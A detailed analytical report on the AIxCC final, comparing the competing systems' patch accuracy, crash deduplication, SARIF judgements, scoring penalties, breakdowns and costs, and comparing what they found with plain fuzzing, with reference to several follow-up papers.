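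More PoVs or longer fuzzing might have exposed the incomplete fixes, since those programs could still crash, but neither would have revealed the wrong colours in libavif. Catching that error takes a test that compares the program's output with the correct picture, or a reviewer who understands the conversion.

### How the finalists compare

In the final, all 11 of Artiphishell's counted patches were correct, as were 83.8% of Atlantis's 37, 79.2% of Buttercup's 24, 31.7% of RoboDuck's 63 and 23.3% of FuzzingBrain's 60. For the laboratory agents, the shares were 54.4% for MultiRetrieval and 62.3% for Claude Code, so the three most accurate systems in the final look much better than either.

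The laboratory percentages, however, cover only patches that had passed the automatic checks. Under the AIxCC (2025) scoring rules, the final's percentages also count failed builds and duplicate patches as wrong, which makes the finalists look worse than they were. Six of Atlantis's patches counted as wrong, for example, but the percentage doesn't show how many were duplicates.

The finalists, however, probably patched easier flaws on average. They mostly patched flaws they had found themselves, while the laboratory agents faced all 63, including some that no finalist had triggered. Artiphishell's perfect record also covers only 11 patches. A system that got one patch in five wrong would still have about a 9% chance of submitting 11 good ones in a row. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges Artiphishell patched.

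*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that 16% to 38% of patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code passed all automatic checks but were semantically incorrect. The 16% figure appears to be Atlantis's error rate under the competition's rules, and that rate can include duplicates as well as incorrect patches.

Comparing results flaw by flaw avoids the problem with percentages. At least one finalist correctly patched 16 planted flaws that both laboratory agents failed to repair. These included the pointer flaws in systemd and libexif, and two flaws in the web server library Mongoose. Mongoose's code exists both as separate files and as one merged file. The crash reports named only the separate files, which misled the agents.

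Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate finalists tended to check patches with several PoVs, fuzzing of the patched code, or review by a model. But the researchers did not test these checks separately, and RoboDuck submitted its bursts of bad patches despite replaying all its PoVs.

The laboratory agents correctly patched nine flaws that no finalist patched. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this was because the agents were more capable, since most finalists had comparable ones. They suggest that the finalists' systems lacked a PoV, had too many repairs waiting or broke down. The nine include the Wireshark flaw on which Atlantis ran out of time. Three others were in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, where Atlantis failed on every challenge without reporting an error.

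These counts imply that the seven finalists together repaired 43 of the 63 flaws, compared with 36 for the two agents. The finalists had the harder task because they had to find most of the flaws first, but their total also combines the results of seven systems. Atlantis correctly patched 27 planted flaws, fewer than either laboratory agent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a varied group of systems can repair flaws a simple agent can't, and weaker evidence that any one system was better at patching.

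That leaves 11 flaws that nobody repaired correctly. Zhang and colleagues discuss seven of them, all in Java: four infinite loops, an integer overflow, a search pattern that took extremely long on certain text, and a disguised backdoor that crashed Java itself. When a program hangs or Java itself crashes, there is often little information about where the fault is. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents specialised tools for these cases, such as one that repairs slow search patterns mathematically.

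### Tests on harder flaws

Shen and colleagues built their benchmark, PatchBench, from 213 C and C++ repair tasks in which the correct fix was outside the functions listed in the stack trace, so an agent could not succeed just by adding a check where the program crashed. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines to make it harder for models to reproduce published fixes from memory. They tested 11 agents, including those of the top three AIxCC teams.

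The three best agents of the 11 stopped the original PoV in over 97% of tasks. The rate fell to between 75% and 82% when their patches also had to stop other crashing inputs made by a fuzzer. It fell to about half when the patched program also had to pass the tests and give the same output as a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and allowing agents to spend more didn't help.

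Shen and colleagues give an example of this problem from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. An agent added a check at the point of the crash, but other routines that read arguments could still crash, and some inputs now silently produced wrong answers.

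For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password chose six serious, real flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. Developers disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix also had to involve several files, functions or routes through the code.

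The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a checking tool, and free exploration. For each flaw, they combined these with nine prompts, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the repair. With 20 attempts per combination, the total was

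6 flaws × 2 models × 3 ways of working × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches.

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the models' patches fixed the flaw without harmful side effects, 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or both. These figures exclude 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the model received only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong.

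More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In the Java framework Spring AI, for example, a program passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often wrote patches that neutralised certain characters in the input. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, because neutralising characters may stop the known attack but leave the component open to another.

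The grading was unreliable. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the results. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a blog post hostile to the company, highlights limits that the paper reports. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches repeated a mistake from the first official fix, and the graders detected it in 24. The true share of clean fixes could therefore be lower than 26%. The study also had no human programmers for comparison, and the first official Linux fix shows that people make such mistakes too.

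1Password's result can't be compared directly with the 37.7% and 45.6% from the laboratory experiment. Those percentages exclude patches that failed an automatic check, whereas 1Password graded patches whether or not they had passed one. It also chose flaws for their complexity and sometimes deliberately misled the models, while many of the competition's flaws could be fixed by changing only a line or two. The 6,080 patches 1Password graded cover only six flaws, and the success rate varied widely among them.

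## Coordinating the parts: duplicates, alerts, submissions and breakdowns

A fuzzer that finds one crashing input usually finds many more, most of them variations on the first. Zhang and colleagues report that Lacrosse produced over 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Each system needed parts to sort the crashes, choose which patches to submit, answer the SARIF reports and keep everything else running for six days. These parts had a large effect on the final ranking, although they found no flaws themselves.

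### Sorting crashes by flaw

Systems usually recognise duplicates by comparing stack traces. In the original picture library, a 65-byte title and a 200-byte title crash the program at the same copy in `read_title`. The traces match, so the system treats the two files as evidence of one flaw. A crash signature is a shorter summary, such as the type of error and the function where it occurred.

To find duplicate crashes, Atlantis compared stack traces. Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster used the grouping method of ClusterFuzz, the software behind OSS-Fuzz. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain grouped crashes by trace or signature, then had a language model judge which ones had the same cause. According to slides by o2lab, the FuzzingBrain team's research group, one central service did this sorting for every PoV and patch. Lacrosse compared hashes of the input files, which catches only exact copies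 because changing a single byte changes the hash.

Traces can make one flaw look like several. In the version of the picture library where `read_title` stores titles of any length, one missing check causes crashes in `draw_caption` and every other function that copies the title, each with a different trace.

Traces can also make several flaws look like one. The five overflows in shadowsocks-libev all crashed in the function `json_parse_ex`, and the crashes differed only in the line number. Zhang and colleagues found that systems grouping crashes by function or by general similarity failed to separate them. Comparing line numbers would have worked here, but it would also count a single flaw as several if it can crash the program on more than one line.

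Hangs are even harder to deduplicate. One PDFBox harness led to six planted flaws, four that caused hangs and two that exhausted memory. The hangs left nearly identical signatures, so the systems merged them.

Under the AIxCC (2025) rules, a system lost far more points by treating two flaws as one than by treating one flaw as two. A second working PoV for the same flaw did not lower a system's accuracy. It could only reduce the speed bonus slightly, because the organisers scored the last PoV submitted for each flaw. A system that treated the five shadowsocks flaws as one and submitted a single PoV lost up to 8 points for the other four, plus any patches and bundles that depended on them. All seven systems submitted each PoV that seemed new as soon as they had it.

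BugBuster's developers learned through testing to treat crashes as separate bugs when in doubt. Team member lkmidas (2025) explains in *Two-year Recap* that they tried the organisers' script for matching stack traces and an agent that used a language model to compare crashes, but both merged separate bugs. The team returned to a cautious rule that used only the crash location and error type, and concentrated on removing duplicate patches because those lowered accuracy.

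### The smallest set of patches

Patches offer another way to recognise duplicates. If a patch written for one PoV also stops another, the two probably have the same cause. Buttercup first grouped PoVs with similar traces and then merged groups that the same patch fixed, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025). BugBuster treated two crashes as duplicates if the patch for each also stopped the other, and it then submitted only one of the patches.

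Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster each calculated a small set of patches that together stopped every known PoV. Suppose a system has four PoVs and three patches for the picture library. PoVs 1 and 2 crash `draw_caption` with long titles, PoV 3 crashes a second function that copies the title, and PoV 4 is a zero-width picture that makes the program divide by zero.

| Patch | PoV 1 | PoV 2 | PoV 3 | PoV 4 |
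|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shorten the copy in `draw_caption` | stopped | stopped | crashes | crashes |
| B: reject long titles in `read_title` | stopped | stopped | stopped | crashes |
| C: reject pictures of zero width | crashes | crashes | crashes | stopped |

Only C stops PoV 4, so the set must include C. B stops the other three PoVs, but A does not stop PoV 3. The smallest set is therefore B and C, and the system should not submit A.

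In the final, PoVs and patches arrived over several hours. If PoV 1 came first, a system might write and submit patch A before PoV 3 showed that the patch was inadequate. Atlantis and Buttercup updated their sets with every new PoV and submitted patches immediately. BugBuster updated its set once an hour. Artiphishell held its patches back for at least an hour to try to find a smaller set.

The systems also differed in how much they recalculated. Atlantis and BugBuster looked only for patches to cover the PoVs that their earlier choices missed. Buttercup and Artiphishell started again from all the PoVs, which can produce a smaller set of patches but may also select a new patch for a flaw that an earlier submission already covers.

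Under the scoring formulas, an hour's delay in a six-hour delta scan took half a point off each correct patch. Submitting A too early would usually have lost the system less. If it also submitted B, C and one correct PoV for each flaw, four of its five counted submissions would be right and the accuracy multiplier would be 0.998, a loss of about 0.03 points on a challenge worth 16 points. With ten surplus patches, however, only four of 14 submissions would be right and the system would lose 26% of its points.

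A larger set of patches could sometimes earn more than the smallest one, because each patch was worth at most 6 points however many flaws it fixed. For the five shadowsocks flaws, five separate correct patches could earn up to 30 points, compared with 6 for a single patch that fixed them all. A maintainer might well prefer the single patch, since the five mistakes were so similar.

### Judging SARIF reports

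The systems had three main ways of judging the final's 13 SARIF reports, eight of which were valid.

| Main method | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match the report to a PoV | Atlantis | 6 of 8 verdicts right |
| Match the report to a PoV | FuzzingBrain | 7 of 7 |
| Match the report to a PoV | Buttercup | 1 of 1 |
| Match the report to a suspected bug | RoboDuck | 62.5% of counted verdicts right |
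| Ask a language model | BugBuster | 10 of 13 |
| Ask a language model | Artiphishell | 9 of 13 |
| Ask a language model | Lacrosse | No verdicts counted |

A PoV can confirm a report, but the lack of one does not prove the report wrong, since the flaw may be hard to trigger. Atlantis and Buttercup therefore gave a verdict only when the location named in the report matched one of their crashes. FuzzingBrain could also accept a report based on a model's judgement, but it could not reject any. As a result, none of the three systems could identify the five invalid reports.

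Matching by location can also pair a PoV with an invalid report. For example, if a report wrongly describes a division by zero in `read_title`, a PoV for the overflow in the same function would seem to confirm it. Atlantis wrongly matched PoVs to two of the invalid reports.

RoboDuck called a report invalid if it found no match in its list of suspected bugs, and changed the verdict if new evidence turned up. This let it answer early and reject reports, but each time it changed a verdict, the earlier one counted as a mistake.

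BugBuster mainly asked a model whether each SARIF report was valid, and fell back on its PoVs when the model was unsure. It scored 9.7 points for SARIF reports, the most of any team. It got ten reports right, but a system that called every report valid would have got eight. With so few reports, BugBuster's score is weak evidence that the model could tell real flaws from false alarms.

The three systems that relied mainly on PoVs together got 14 of 16 verdicts right, compared with 19 of 26 for BugBuster and Artiphishell combined. The three were more accurate partly because they gave no verdict on most of the hard cases. A maintainer with a long list of false alarms would also need a system that can dismiss them.

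### Bundles

Linking findings correctly was fairly easy. Of the 99 bundles in the final, 91 were correct. Most of them (85) linked only a PoV and a patch, and that link was usually already established because the system had written the patch to stop that PoV. Teams could also revise bundles until the deadline without losing any speed bonus, so Buttercup rebuilt its bundles whenever it merged two groups of crashes.

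Patches written without a PoV had no such link. RoboDuck added one if it later found a matching PoV, while FuzzingBrain did not. Only three bundles linked a patch to a SARIF report and had no PoV, and two of those were wrong. All ten bundles that linked a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report were correct, and Atlantis submitted seven of them.

Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because the patch was bad, and the other linked findings that did not belong together. FuzzingBrain submitted five of the eight and lost 1.1 points overall on its Java bundles. Bundles therefore mostly increased the reward for good patches. Atlantis earned 136.2 points from them, about a third of its total.

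### The accuracy penalty and second place

| System | Correct bundles | Bundle points | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 35 of 36 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 19 of 19 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 17 of 19 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 8 of 13 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | 7 of 7 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 4 of 4 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
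| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

RoboDuck finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Without the accuracy penalty, it would have finished 7 points ahead, 227.0 to 220.0. Second place paid $1.5 million more than third. Trail of Bits says the two keys to its result were accuracy and scoring well on every kind of task.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that RoboDuck's bursts of bad patches came from generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Inaccurate PoVs contributed too, since only 61.8% of RoboDuck's counted PoVs were correct. RoboDuck also submitted patches without a PoV, but this policy may have gained at least as many points as it lost. Team Atlanta credit Theori with three correct patches of this kind, which could have earned between 9 and 18 points before any penalty.

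Atlantis could write patches without a PoV, but after debating the risk and testing on an internal benchmark, the team decided not to submit any. Atlantis won by more than 170 points, so it would have won either way.

The gap between second and third place was also smaller than the 12 points available for a single flaw with a quick PoV, patch and bundle, so one more success could have reversed the order. Both systems had stopped working long before the end of the final.

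### Queues, clusters and model budgets

Most of the systems consisted of many programs running on many machines. Developers usually package each program in a container with everything it needs to run. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts one separately built container image for RoboDuck, four for FuzzingBrain, 16 for BugBuster and 53 for Artiphishell. Several teams used Kubernetes to distribute containers across a cluster of machines.

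In BugBuster, one component stored each incoming challenge in a database, and a scheduler put jobs into queues. The fuzzers, the seed writer and the static analysis each took jobs from their own queue. Another component replayed the crashes and removed false ones. Patch agents then worked on the remaining crashes, and a final component submitted the results.

Queues let each part work at its own speed, and the team could add copies of whichever part fell behind. But BugBuster's queue software crashed under the load in the second of the three rehearsals. The team considered replacing it, then decided to make the other components handle its errors better.

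Lacrosse used a simpler layout. According to lkmidas, all its worker machines ran the same code, could do any job and communicated only with a central scheduler. This avoided having to connect many specialised parts to one another, but it made the whole system depend on the scheduler.

Each system also had to control its spending on models. Five of the seven teams sent their requests through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to models from different companies. Each of these teams added its own ways to track costs, enforce limits and choose models. Chin and colleagues note that an uncontrolled system can spend over $1,000 an hour. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can make in a given time, and BugBuster began to reach these limits in the second rehearsal. In the final, the seven systems made 1.9 million model requests for a total of about $82,000, according to DARPA, or roughly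 four cents each.

### Faults that the rehearsals exposed

The rehearsals revealed faults that small tests had missed. In the first, BugBuster's main fuzzers stopped halfway because their collection of seeds had become too large to compress and unpack. The team added a component that discarded redundant seeds, but it was too slow for the second rehearsal, so they wrote a faster one.

Buttercup was the best system in the first rehearsal. In the second, it failed after three of 18 challenges because of a problem with filename length. When Trail of Bits later reran the round, Buttercup succeeded on every challenge.

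Atlantis's patching system was not supposed to edit harnesses, so Team Atlanta had blocked changes to any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, a last test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects. The filter treated every file in such a project as a harness, so Atlantis would not have patched any of them. The team had already fixed numerous bugs over seven rounds of testing without noticing this one. They corrected it in time, and later found that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

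### Breakdowns in the final

In each of the final's seven phases, the organisers released all the challenges at once. Atlantis was ahead by late in the second phase but built most of its lead later, after close rivals had stopped.

For some of the breakdowns there is a known cause. For others, the records show only that a system produced nothing.

| System or project | Established | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
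| Buttercup | No activity after the third phase | Why it stopped |
| RoboDuck | No activity after the fourth phase | Why it stopped, and whether it had also had trouble with Wireshark |
| Lacrosse | The scheduler ran out of memory early in the final | Whether the flood of duplicate PoVs was responsible |
| BugBuster | A bug in the submission code cost it most of its patch points | How many of its unsubmitted patches were correct |
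| Artiphishell | The team had set the model budget incorrectly | How many points this cost |
| Atlantis | It failed on both Apache POI challenges without reporting an error | How many of the seven planted flaws it would otherwise have found |
| Wireshark | Its build output came to about 1 TB | Which systems' failures this explains |

Wireshark mattered because it contained 12 of the 63 planted flaws. It has 47 harnesses, each of which took up about 20.9 GB when compiled, so building them all required

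47 × 20.9 GB ≈ 980 GB.

This could fill a machine's disk or exhaust its memory. Zhang and colleagues say only that RoboDuck "may have had issues" with Wireshark. Team Atlanta noticed that Atlantis did well on Wireshark while other systems struggled.

The duplicates plausibly contributed to Lacrosse's breakdown. A system that recognises only exact copies treats each slightly different file as a new finding, and every finding creates more work. But the scheduler failed after many duplicates had arrived, which does not prove that they caused the failure.

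BugBuster's failure is better documented. The organisers settled the rules on duplicate patches and accuracy late in the preparations, and the team wrote two components to handle them just before the deadline. About 12 hours before the organisers announced the results, lkmidas described testing these components as a nightmare. In the final, BugBuster was credited with only four patches for its 41 vulnerabilities. The fuzzers' results supported the team's preference for simple, stable methods, but the team lost points because of one of its newest components.

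Smaller problems also made systems miss flaws they were capable of finding. A flaw in systemd crashed the program only when the harness ran the same input a second time. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times, but some systems ran it once, detected no crash and discarded a valid PoV. The libavif and PDFBox challenges came with their own versions of the fuzzing software, which interfered with the systems' versions. Detecting a flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a sanitizer for integer overflows. Several teams had included one, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

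These breakdowns make it hard to infer a system's ability from its score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low score could reflect a lack of ability, an outage or a choice of strategy, and that the records aren't enough to tell which. Teams uploaded only some of their logs, and the entries were not always in order. A high score is more informative, because a system can't earn points for something it is unable to do.

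The Java scores are fairer to compare because nearly all the Java flaws came in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. RoboDuck earned the most points for Java PoVs (31.6), followed by FuzzingBrain (29.7) and Atlantis (27.0). RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain relied mainly on language models to write PoVs, which probably helped because ordinary fuzzing is weak on Java. The comparison is still imperfect because Atlantis scored nothing on Apache POI.

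### Why the released systems were hard to reuse

The organisers of AIxCC wanted software developers to adopt the published systems quickly. Chin and colleagues, who examined the code of all seven systems, found that outsiders could still hardly use them more than six months later. Most of these researchers are at Georgia Tech, the university at the centre of Team Atlanta.

One of the three barriers they identified was duplicated infrastructure. Every team had built its own tools for managing model budgets, rebuilding patched programs and rerunning PoVs, and each must now update those tools separately whenever a model provider or cloud service changes something.

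Another barrier was dependence on the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage, and it relied on Microsoft's Azure cloud to add machines while it ran.

The last barrier was that nobody could easily separate one part from the rest of a system. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patcher, a researcher who wanted to combine them would have to rebuild one part inside the other system. This also made it hard to measure what any one technique contributed.

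Outsiders can use some of the systems, so the claim that they could not is too strong. The paper itself lists standalone versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, and a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Trail of Bits says Buttercup now runs on a laptop. But a standalone version removes only the dependence on the cloud, and its parts are still hard to separate.

### How OSS-CRS separates and combines the parts

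The researchers address this with OSS-CRS, an open-source framework for running these systems or parts of them on an ordinary machine. It accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format. It first prepares the analysis tools, which a user can keep for later projects, then compiles the chosen project and runs the tools on it. A single configuration file sets each tool's limits on processor cores, memory and spending on model calls. When a tool reaches its spending limit, a shared gateway refuses further requests.

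Tools in OSS-CRS share files instead of communicating directly. Each tool saves its seeds, PoVs, patches and suspected bugs in a folder, and a background program copies them to the other tools. A fuzzer from one team can therefore supply a PoV to another team's patching agent, though neither team designed the two to work together. If one tool crashes, the others can keep working with the files it has already shared.

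The framework detects duplicates by hashing files, so it has the same weakness as Lacrosse's method. It counts two PoVs for the same flaw as different if they differ by a single byte. Because a shared component does this check, developers could switch to comparing stack traces without changing every tool.

To test the framework, Chin and colleagues split the bug-finding side of Atlantis into its three subsystems and adapted each one. This took about one working day for the Java subsystem, three for Multilang and over four for the C subsystem. They also added a patching tool that uses Claude Code, and plain libFuzzer as a baseline.

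The adapted version ran on one 32-core machine with a model budget of $50 per 24-hour run, and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. It kept the main fuzzers and agents but dropped several other parts, including the backup fuzzers for C and the concolic execution engines. The researchers expected to lose little by dropping concolic execution because it had produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the final, though that figure doesn't count any help it gave the fuzzers.

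OSS-CRS still needs someone to write a harness and build instructions for each project, and Atlantis is the only finalist system the paper reports adapting. Researchers could use the framework to run the controlled experiment that the final lacked, comparing the same fuzzer with and without a language-model component on equal budgets. Chin and colleagues showed that tools can exchange findings through the framework, but left it to future work to measure whether a combination finds or fixes more than its parts do alone.

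## What the systems found in the final, compared with fuzzing alone

Atlantis won the final with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than Buttercup in second place. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the points, after deductions for inaccuracy. The last column, from Kim and colleagues, counts the vulnerabilities each system triggered, including some that the organisers had not planted.

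| System | PoVs | Patches | Bundles | SARIF | Final score | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 6.0 | 392.8 | 43 |
| Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 1.0 | 219.4 | 28 |
| RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 4.9 | 210.7 | 34 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 6.2 | 153.7 | 28 |
| Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 135.9 | 28 |
| BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 105.0 | 41 |
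| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1 |

The ranking depended much more on patching than finding vulnerabilities. Atlantis beat BugBuster by only 9.5 points on PoVs, but by 156.8 on patches and 125.2 on bundles, nearly all of which included a patch. RoboDuck earned slightly more than Buttercup for both PoVs and patches but fell behind on bundles.

### Two sets of totals

At the award ceremony, Carney reported that the seven systems together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. The numbers found and patched did not change, so no system had found any of the seven flaws removed from the total. DARPA did not explain the error, but the extra seven may have come from the five unscored challenges, which are also included in the award slides.

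The corrected announcement still gives the wrong patch rate for "the vulnerabilities identified." The teams patched 43 flaws, which is about 80% of the 54 that the systems found. The announcement's figure of 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched.

Kim and colleagues' results table also gives the figures 43 and 61%, but for the vulnerabilities that Atlantis alone found. The match is a coincidence, and the percentage is misleading because some of Atlantis's 43 were not among the planted flaws.

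### What the results cost

The seven teams spent about $355,500 during the final, 38% of the $945,000 available to them. The last two columns show each team's total spending per point scored and per vulnerability found.

| System | Cloud computing | Models | Total | Per point | Per vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $263 | $2,400 |
| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $181 | $1,410 |
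| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $151 | $940 |
| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $491 | $2,690 |
| Artiphishell | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $425 | $2,060 |
| BugBuster | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $379 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | $813 | $7,800 |

About 94% of the model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Atlantis spent about two-thirds of its model money on Anthropic. The award slides list three OpenAI models as the ones Atlantis used most because, as Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* explains, the list counts requests rather than dollars.

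Ranking the teams by spending on language models gives almost the final order, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain swapped. Trail of Bits called the models "money well-spent" because the top two teams had spent the most on them. But the pattern doesn't show that the spending caused the scores, since a system that keeps running will both spend more and score more than one that breaks down. The pattern also largely disappears when the teams are ranked by vulnerabilities found, because BugBuster came second on that measure with only $1,100 of model calls.

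DARPA's best-known cost figure is $152. The award slides give it as the cost per "task success", meaning a PoV, patch, SARIF judgement or bundle, while the later announcement gives it as the cost per "competition task". Neither source includes the number of successes used to calculate it.

Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply 431 correct submissions in the final: 203 PoVs, 99 patches, 38 SARIF judgements and 91 bundles. Adding the incorrect submissions that counted towards accuracy gives 590. No combination of these counts with the teams' spending gives $152.

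| Spending | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ($355,500) | 431 correct submissions | $825 |
| Everything ($355,500) | 590 correct and incorrect submissions | $603 |
| Models only ($78,800) | 431 correct submissions | $183 |
| Models only ($78,800) | 590 correct and incorrect submissions | $134 |

DARPA's totals are slightly higher, at $359,000 overall and $82,000 for models. It would have had to divide the overall total by about 2,360 successes to get $152. That is possible if it counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent over 1,200 PoVs for one flaw. If it divided only the model spending, it would have needed about 540 successes, more than the number of correct submissions. DARPA has not published a definition that settles this.

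DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty usually pays for one new flaw, whereas a system could score four successes on the same flaw. The cost per vulnerability found is a closer comparison, and it was between $940 and $2,690 for every system except Lacrosse. That range still compares well with many bounties, but it excludes the cost of developing the systems and writing the harnesses.

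### How much plain fuzzing could find

No team entered a plain fuzzer in the final, so Zhang and colleagues tested one afterwards on the 63 planted flaws. They ran the ordinary fuzzer from Atlantis-Multilang, without its language-model components, using the final's OSS-Fuzz settings. Each harness had 16 processor cores, which shared useful inputs. A run lasted up to six hours per harness and stopped early if the fuzzer had found every planted flaw there. They did three runs, totalling 8,906 CPU-hours, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

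Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The first three rows below follow from the published totals, and the last is what remains.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the finalists' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The seven systems together found 54 flaws, so 32 of the fuzzer's 34 were among them and two were not.

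The baseline used little computing power by the standards of the final. Kim and colleagues planned for about 1,500 cores on a 12-hour full scan and 3,000 on a six-hour delta scan, or 18,000 core-hours per challenge in either case. The baseline's three runs over all the planted flaws used half that in total.

But the baseline also had a large advantage. The researchers ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, while the finalists had to divide their computers among all of a project's harnesses, of which Wireshark had 47. The baseline also only did fuzzing, and nobody had to keep it running for six days alongside a patching system.

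Its high success rate in C partly reflects how the organisers chose the flaws. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, which, according to the organisers' notes, were meant to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Most of the 21 were easy to trigger. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of FuzzingBrain whose background fuzzer triggered each of Wireshark's six delta-scan flaws within 23 seconds. That fuzzer had the right harness and could use seeds written by a model, so this was not quite fuzzing alone.

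Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the poor result in Java. The inputs usually need more structure, as with XML documents. Many of the Java flaws make the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The seeds that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java projects are also worse.

Atlantis's logs from the final show a similar divide between C and Java. Its ordinary fuzzer, or the seeds supplied with the challenge, produced a crash on 30 of the 35 C harnesses but only five of the 13 Java harnesses where Atlantis had a verified PoV. Inputs from other components may have helped the fuzzer.

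### The 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed

Every system except Lacrosse found between seven and 16 planted flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 15 of them in delta scans. Given the totals, plain fuzzing found at most 13 of the 30 delta-scan flaws but at least 21 of the 33 full-scan flaws.

One of the 15 was in FreeRDP, where a code change let the program write past the end of a buffer. A finalist's model could read the change, detect the missing length check and write an input for that code. The plain fuzzer had no information about the change, so it tested old code as much as new code. FuzzingBrain V2 later triggered this flaw in ten minutes, for $3.71.

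Some changes gave a less direct hint. In two of the curl challenges, the program called the faulty function through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to call. Searching the code for the function's name does not find such calls, but the systems still worked out how to reach the function.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this success to the models' ability to use the code changes as hints. But the delta scans also used different projects from most of the full scans, and a different kind of flaw. Nobody tested the systems on the same flaws without the code changes, so it is unclear how much the hints helped.

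Other flaws required an input in a complicated format. A PDF file can contain a form written in XML, and PDFBox read such forms with an insecure setting that let the XML refer to outside files. To trigger this flaw, an input had to be a readable PDF containing a valid form whose XML referred to an outside file. Random changes to an ordinary PDF are very unlikely to produce this. A language model can work out the format from the source code, and may already have learned it in training. This task was a full scan, so the systems had no code change to guide them.

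A third group had logical conditions that gave a fuzzer no feedback as it got closer to meeting them. In one Apache Commons Compress challenge, the program cleaned up file paths before it had finished converting unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could, for example, write the two dots that mean "go up a folder" in a special Unicode form. The dots would pass the clean-up, then turn into ordinary dots and lead the program outside the intended folder. Coverage would not indicate which characters were nearly right, but a model can recognise the mistake by reading the order of the two steps in the source code.

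### Flaws that the finalists missed

Together, the seven systems found all but two of the flaws that plain fuzzing found. Individual systems missed many more. By the count in *PATCHISLAND*, Atlantis triggered 33 planted flaws, one fewer than the plain fuzzer. At least seven of those 33 were flaws the fuzzer had missed, so Atlantis missed at least eight that the fuzzer found. By the same reasoning, Buttercup missed at least 13.

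Zhang and colleagues blame these misses on engineering problems rather than weak bug-finding methods. The problems included builds that filled the disk, the wrong sanitizer and systems that stopped running. The laboratory fuzzer avoided most of them because the researchers had prepared each target for it.

Of the seven flaws that neither the systems nor the fuzzer found, two were the curl flaws hidden behind bit operations and encryption. A model can understand each step of such a calculation and still get the final bytes wrong, because a small error in one step carries through to the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for checking the intermediate results would help.

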